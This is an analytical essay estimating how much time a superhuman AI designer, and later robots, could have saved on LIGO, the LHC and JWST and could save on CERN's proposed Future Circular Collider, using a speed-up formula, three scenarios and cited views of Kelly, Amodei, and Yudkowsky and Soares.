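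Of these tools, Deep Loop Shaping has the clearest use in a project like LIGO. It could shorten commissioning, which took more than four years for the initial detectors, and it adds no hardware that would need proving first. But engineers can't use it until the mirrors are hanging, because it learns from measurements of them. It also works only on noise that engineers have already traced to a control, and they still hadn't traced Advanced LIGO's largest low-frequency noise when it made its first detection.

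## How much time a superhuman designer could save

Particle colliders often come up in arguments about how much AI could speed up science. In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued that people who expect a very intelligent AI to transform the world overnight confuse intelligence with work. He wrote that we have to build very large and complicated machines to find out what happens to subatomic particles, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new "without a Collider". He didn't think simulations would avoid the need for experiments, because somebody has to check simulations against real processes, which run at their own speed.

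Kelly's argument that cleverness can't replace the LHC doesn't settle how long the machine has to take to build. He expects a very capable AI to accelerate science, so one can agree with him that physicists need the LHC and still think that cleverer designers at CERN would have switched it on years earlier.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also uses particle physics as his example of a field short of data. He writes that physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically, except "perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator", and he doesn't estimate how much time that would save. He also lists the speed of the physical world, the unpredictability of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics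 as limits on what intelligence can do. He expects a clever AI to find ways around some of these limits over time.

Amodei has in mind a more powerful AI than the superhuman designer, which only designs. The AI he describes thinks 10 to 100 times faster than people, runs as millions of copies, orders materials, and controls robots and laboratory equipment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous, respond to the objection that experiments are slow in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but they think a better mind needs fewer experiments and can do them faster. They say it could get more out of old data, find quicker tests, run many rough tests side by side,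 combine several tests in one, build equipment that tests faster, or build something that works whichever guess is right.

Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, whose managers kept looking for whatever was slowing it down. It finished two years early on a 15-year plan (13%) and $300 million under its $3 billion budget (10%). Those savings are modest, but projects of that size don't usually finish early.

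### Trying the replies on real cases

More careful reasoning would have made some tests unnecessary. Four design reviews missed a net force on the supports of the LHC's inner triplet magnets, which a simple balance of forces would have revealed. But nobody could have deduced how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons, and this absorption shut down Hanford's B reactor. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that old data often contain an answer nobody has noticed, but for frontier instruments the data often don't exist, because nobody has used the material in that way before. JWST's engineers had to stress beryllium samples to learn how much they crept.

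Those samples also made testing faster, because engineers could test a small piece of metal instead of a whole mirror. CERN similarly looked for misplaced coil turns by running 8 A through the magnets at room temperature instead of cooling each one first. Human engineers found both shortcuts, so a superhuman designer could save time only on the tests they left slow. JWST's cold test was one of those slow tests until reviewers cut the plan from 167 days to 90.

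Running tests side by side works when the candidates are independent, as with the rival mirrors that different firms made for JWST. It worked less well for LIGO's tuning, because the loudest noise sources hid the quieter ones and engineers had to remove them roughly in order of loudness.

Combining tests might have helped LIGO more. Engineers could have deliberately worsened dozens of disturbances at once, each at its own frequency, instead of one at a time, and the designer could have separated their effects by calculation. This would have sped up diagnosis but not repairs, such as installing Livingston's active isolation system, which took about three months.

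New test equipment takes time to build and install. After the 2008 accident, CERN built a system to look for bad joints all around the LHC, and installing it became the task that determined when the LHC could restart.

Engineers can build in spare capacity when they aren't sure what an instrument will need. This worked well at Hanford, where DuPont's 504 spare fuel channels saved the reactor. LIGO's wide vacuum pipes left room for detectors that nobody had designed yet. JWST's engineers could rarely do this because the telescope had a tight mass limit, although they did give it extra cooling capacity.

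Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that engineers take far more care over space probes than over software because they can't cheaply try again. This was true of JWST, and that care took up much of its ten years of assembly and testing. A designer who was right the first time could have made some of the checks unnecessary, but only if other people trusted the designer enough to drop them. Many of the checks were also meant to catch technicians' mistakes rather than flaws in the design.

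An earlier answer to Kelly, the blog post *Think Twice* (2013), cites the Second World War, when engineers developed radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons within about six years. The post gives a subjective estimate that innovation ran three to four times faster than before the war. It attributes the speedup to more money, more scientists, harder work and better contact between scientists. A very capable AI could supply the last three, but the money came from governments.

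### Where the years went

The table sorts each instrument's lead time by what was holding up the project. It combines fabrication and testing because engineers went back and forth between them during the prototype years, and the records rarely separate them. Most entries are ranges because some months could belong to more than one row, so the rows can't all be at the top of their ranges at once.

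| Years spent on | LIGO | LHC | JWST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design thinking | 2 to 8 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 5 |
| Fabrication and testing | 21 to 26 | 15 to 23 | 17 to 19 |
| Funding and decisions | 11 to 17 | 1 to 3 | 8 to 11 |
| Rework | Not separable from testing | 1 to 2.5 | 2 to 3 |
| Collecting data | 0 to 3 | 2.3 | Days |
| Lead time | 43 | 28 | 33 |

LIGO's design row includes up to two years when Weiss's group worked only on paper, two to five years spent deciding what to try next on the prototypes before 1989, and up to a year and a half spent on the design of the vacuum tubes and the last tuning. The prototype figure is based on the earlier guess that thinking took between a sixth and a half of the prototype work, applied here to the 1980s. The funding row is longer than the 5 to 9 years of identifiable waits because it also includes the years when money was scarce, before the NSF paid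 for two prototypes in 1980.

The design row for the LHC includes one to two years of work on paper, up to four years of decisions during the magnet programme, and a few months spent investigating the accident. For JWST, it includes up to three years when a convincing design might have won funding sooner, plus one to two years of paper designs and choices for the mirror.

### The speed-up formula

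Suppose thinking takes up a share f of a project, and a designer thinks s times faster. Then

new time = old time × [(1 − f) + f/s].

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with a shopping trip. It takes three hours, two of them on horseback, and a car is ten times faster than the horse. Here f is 2/3 and s is 10, so the trip by car takes 3 × (1/3 + 2/30) = 1.2 hours. That is only two and a half times faster, and no car could get the trip below the hour spent in the shop.

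For the LHC, the highest estimate of f is 6/28, or 0.21. A designer who thought 10 times faster would have cut the 28 years to 22.6, one who thought 100 times faster to 22.1, and an infinitely fast one to 22. Thinking more than about 10 times faster would have saved little extra time, so it makes almost no difference here where in Amodei's range of 10 to 100 the AI falls.

The share f must count only time on the critical path. JWST's engineers ran twelve cycles of their combined computer models, which would have taken three to six years back to back. Adding those years to the design row would raise the highest estimate of f from 0.15 to 0.33, and the formula would then give a saving of up to 11 years. Much of that time would not actually be saved, because factories were polishing mirrors during the same years and would not have finished sooner.

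A project's budget is also a poor guide to how much time a superhuman designer could save. Design may have accounted for 12 to 23% of JWST's spending, but engineers spent much of that money while other work determined the schedule.

Even with the right f, the formula gives an upper limit on the time that faster thinking could save, because once the longest chain of tasks shrinks, a different chain may become the longest. The formula also leaves out the time that better thinking could save by preventing failed tests and repairs. Time spent on those is in the part of the formula that s doesn't reduce.

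### Three cases

In case A, the designer does all the design thinking instantly and everything else happens as it did, which removes the design row from the table.

Case B adds flawless procedures and designs that are easy to make and test. LIGO might have saved half a year to two years with a plan that passed the 1992–93 reviews. Tuning the initial detectors faster might have saved another one to four years, or skipping them about five. The LHC could have saved up to five years: two on learning to make the cable, one on the helium line, half a year on the inner triplets, and one and a half on the accident and the low-energy running that followed. JWST's assembly and testing might have taken half a year to two years less, and an honest budget that officials believed might have saved up to 1.3 years more.

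Case C adds steady money and quick decisions. The savings overlap too much here for simple subtraction, so it is safer to add up what remains. LIGO would still have needed:

- 4 to 8 years to build and run prototypes
- 1 to 2 years for approval and sites
- 5 to 6 years to build the observatories and install the initial detectors
- up to 7 years to tune and use those detectors, or none if the team skipped them
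- 4 to 6 years to make and install the advanced detectors
- about a year to tune them

JWST would have needed 4 to 5 years to develop its mirror, about 7 to make the parts, 4 to 8 to assemble and test the observatory, and 1 to 1.5 for approval and commissioning. The low figure for assembly assumes that steady funding would have prevented the launch from slipping from 2015 to 2018. NASA's review panel had warned of such a delay if the agency capped annual spending.

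For the LHC, case C saves only about half a year more than case B, because the Council took only a year to approve the project. Money or cable problems might have caused the two-year delay from 2005 to 2007, but those two years can count only once toward the time saved.

| Lead time in years | LIGO from 1972 | LIGO from 1989 | LHC from 1984 | JWST from 1989 | JWST from 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
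| Actual | 43 | 26 | 28 | 33 | 24 |
| A: instant design | 35 to 41 | 24 to 26 | 22 to 27 | 28 to 32 | 22 to 23 |
| B: also flawless procedures and easier designs | 28 to 40 | 17 to 24 | 17 to 27 | 25 to 31 | 19 to 22 |
| C: also steady money and quick decisions | 15 to 30 | 11 to 22 | 16 to 26 | 16 to 22 | 15 to 21 |

If only the design became instant, any lead time would shrink by at most about a fifth. For LIGO, this would save at most two years, counting from the 1989 construction proposal.

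### What moves the estimates most

For LIGO and JWST, the assumption about money and decisions matters most. Going from case B to case C shortens the middle of the range by roughly 11 years for LIGO and 9 for JWST, while instant design shortens it by about 5 and 3. A designer has no obvious way to bring about the funding and decisions that case C assumes. A cheaper or more convincing design might help, but it would not have changed who paid for CERN or made the House subcommittee support LIGO.

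The estimates for LIGO also depend on when the laser was ready. If nobody had demonstrated the required laser before 2005, and the NSF had funded the advanced detectors that same year, making the parts would have taken until 2007, installation until 2011 and tuning until 2012. Even the best designer would then have saved only about three years. A weaker laser might have been enough, because Advanced LIGO's arms held only an eighth of the planned light when it made its first detection. But nobody knew beforehand that the waves would be strong enough to detect with so little light.

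The LHC's estimates depend mostly on its magnet prototypes. All three cases assume that CERN still had to build and test nearly all of them, which took 7 to 12 years, not counting time spent thinking. If a superhuman designer had needed only half of that work, the LHC would have been finished another four to six years sooner. Halving the same kind of work would have saved two to four years on LIGO and two or three on JWST.

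This is where Kelly's view and the reply to it differ. The record somewhat favors Kelly on the magnets, because the problems came from friction, tiny gaps and differences in workmanship. But human engineers built those prototypes to answer questions that occurred to them one after another. A better designer would surely have used each magnet to answer more questions, though it is hard to say how many magnets that would have saved.

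### A check against other projects

LIGO-India comes closest to case A, and it received the detector as well as the design. If it starts observing in the early 2030s, it will have taken at least 20 years from the 2011 proposal, not far below the 24 to 26 years estimated for LIGO from 1989 in case A. The comparison makes the estimate look a little better than it should, since India's approvals took longer than America's, while its physicists had no prototypes to build.

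NASA's Roman telescope had a donated mirror and fairly steady funding in its later years. Astronomers recommended it in 2010, and NASA plans to release its first images in December 2026, 16 years later. Under Case C, JWST would take 15 to 21 years from its 1998 design. Roman should have been quicker because it had no folding mirror or sunshield to develop, but it waited several years for its formal start.

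The B reactor is harder to reconcile with the estimates, because it reached full power five and a half years after Szilard's proposal, faster than any instrument in case C. Part of the reason is that a reactor with spare channels can tolerate mistakes that a telescope can't. But case C also assumes the work is done in roughly the order people did it, while the Army started building the reactor before the drawings were finished. A superhuman planner with steady funding would also have overlapped more of the work, as CERN did when it ordered its magnet tooling early, so the estimates for case C are probably somewhat too long.

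### The Future Circular Collider

CERN's proposed successor to the LHC is a ring 90.7 km around, under France and Switzerland. The first machine in the tunnel, FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons and study the Higgs boson much more precisely than the LHC can. In May 2026 the CERN Council made it the preferred option and asked for enough information to decide by 2028 (CERN, 2026). A note from France's public debate commission allows for a decision in 2028 or 2029 (CNDP, 2026).

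The detailed timeline comes from Arduini, Benedikt and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of future collider options*.

| Work | Years | What it mostly consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Concept, route and feasibility study | 2014 to 2025 | Design thinking and ground surveys |
| Council's decision | 2028 at the earliest | Funding and decisions |
| Environmental evaluation and permits | 2026 to 2031 | Funding and decisions |
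| Development of the main technologies | Until 2031 | Prototypes and tests |
| Technical design report | 2032 | Design thinking |
| Tunnel, shafts and caverns | 2033 to 2041 | Fabrication |
| Cooling, power and other services | 2039 to 2043 | Fabrication |
| Installation of the accelerator | 2041 to 2045 | Fabrication |
| Hardware tests | 2042 to mid-2046 | Testing |
| Tuning with beams | Mid-2046 to 2047 | Testing |
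| Start of physics | 2048 | |

CERN's *Projet du futur collisionneur circulaire* (2026), the official summary for the public debate, puts construction a year earlier, from 2032 to 2040, but still gives the late 2040s for the collider's start. June 2026 slides from China's Institute of High Energy Physics (IHEP, 2026) give a target of about 2045 to 2048. According to CERN, Alain Blondel, one of the physicists who proposed a circular Higgs factory, dates the concept to 2011. A start in 2048 would make the lead time from then 37 years, nine more than the LHC's.

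By the end of 2026, 16 of those years will have passed, so a designer who arrived then could only affect the remaining 21. Arduini and colleagues say that preparation for the digging mainly sets the pace, followed by the digging itself and the installation. Technology development runs alongside the permits. The vacuum system and the equipment that accelerates the beams each need five or six years of development but only 10 to 12 person-years of staff time, or about two people at a time. This suggests that either most of the time will go on making and testing hardware or the budget is small. A faster thinker would probably not help much in either case.

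CERN's planners have already found one time saving a superhuman designer might look for. In the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), they plan to hand over the tunnel in stages, so that crews can install equipment in finished stretches while other crews are still digging.

The LHC also constrains FCC's schedule. CERN plans to run the LHC until the end of 2041, and Arduini and colleagues say the most labour-intensive installation and commissioning can happen only towards the end of that programme and after it. If FCC's tunnel were ready three years early, it might stand empty until the LHC's staff were free. CERN faces the same conflict with a rival proposal, the linear collider CLIC. Engineers think they could build CLIC in seven years, but its timeline allows ten, partly to avoid conflict with the LHC.

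The estimates below therefore cover three cases. Case A saves up to two years between the permits and the first digging. Case B saves another half a year to two years on installation, testing and tuning. Case C shortens the time before digging starts from six years to between one and three.

| Start of physics | The LHC's staff are busy until 2041 | CERN can staff both projects or close the LHC early |
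|---|---|---|
| Official timeline | 2048 | 2048 |
| A: instant design | 2048 | 2046 to 2048 |
| B: also flawless procedures and easier designs | 2046 to 2047 | 2044 to 2047 |
| C: also steady money and quick decisions | 2046 to 2047 | 2041 to 2044 |

With the LHC's staff busy, quick decisions in 2027 would let crews finish the tunnel sooner but would not bring the first physics forward. Even in the best case, the collider would start about 14 years from now, because crews would still have to dig for about eight years and then install and test the machine.

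The funding isn't settled either. CERN expects the collider to cost 15 billion francs over 15 years. According to Swissinfo's *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, half should come from member states. CERN hopes for 2.7 billion francs from the European Union, and private donors have promised €860 million, which would leave a gap of about 4 billion francs. Germany supports the collider in principle but objects to using the EU budget, and WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) expected difficult negotiations as of late October. CERN is also considering raising members' contributions by 1.5% a year for eight years, a total rise of about 13%.

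A designer might help most here by making the collider cheaper. The obvious cut, from four collision points to two, would save about 15%, or 2.3 billion francs. That is a little over half of the gap, and physicists would lose a good deal of data. Civil engineering makes up 40% of the estimated cost, so a cheaper way to dig would help more than a cheaper magnet.

Arduini and colleagues think CERN could start the proton collider planned for the same tunnel in the mid-2050s if it went straight to that machine and technology were the only constraint. As the second phase, after FCC-ee, the collider would start in the mid-2070s, so money and the order of construction can add about 20 years.

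### Robots and more factories

So far the designer has had no hands. If robots could also do the building, the formula needs a separate speed-up for each kind of work:

new time = old time × (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …),

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the shares of the critical path and add up to 1. Fabrication and testing took 15 to 23 of the LHC's 28 years. Doing that work twice as fast would have saved 7 to 11 years, more than the 1 to 6 that instant design would have saved.

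More machines can't speed up everything. If every JWST segment had had its own machines and test chamber, the mirrors would have taken 4.7 years instead of 8.5. They couldn't have been finished sooner because the steps for each segment have to be done in order on a single piece of beryllium, which must be cut before it can be polished. LIGO could have baked all its vacuum tubes at once, but each module would still have needed 30 days of heat. Robots would probably have helped most with JWST's final assembly. By 2018 Northrop Grumman was short of experienced people for its night shifts, and robots as skilled as its best technicians could have worked around the clock.

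Better design and more labour are separate assumptions because better design is much easier to supply. An AI that can design a magnet can start as soon as someone has a computer to run it on, whereas robots and factories take time and money to build. If CERN had paid for twice as many dipole factories, the factories would have finished sooner but then had no more dipoles to make.

Faster building can also create new disputes. Digging the FCC would produce about 8.1 million cubic metres of loose rock over five years. If conveyors carried it away for eight hours a day, 22 days a month, as CERN has considered, they would have to move about 6,000 cubic metres per working day. Twice as many boring machines would double that daily volume, and people living near the shafts would have a say in whether CERN got its permits.

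Amodei expects the two assumptions to merge eventually, because a clever enough AI could design the robots and factories too. The time saved on an instrument that starts construction in the 2030s then depends less on how well the AI designs colliders than on how many robots exist when CERN needs them.
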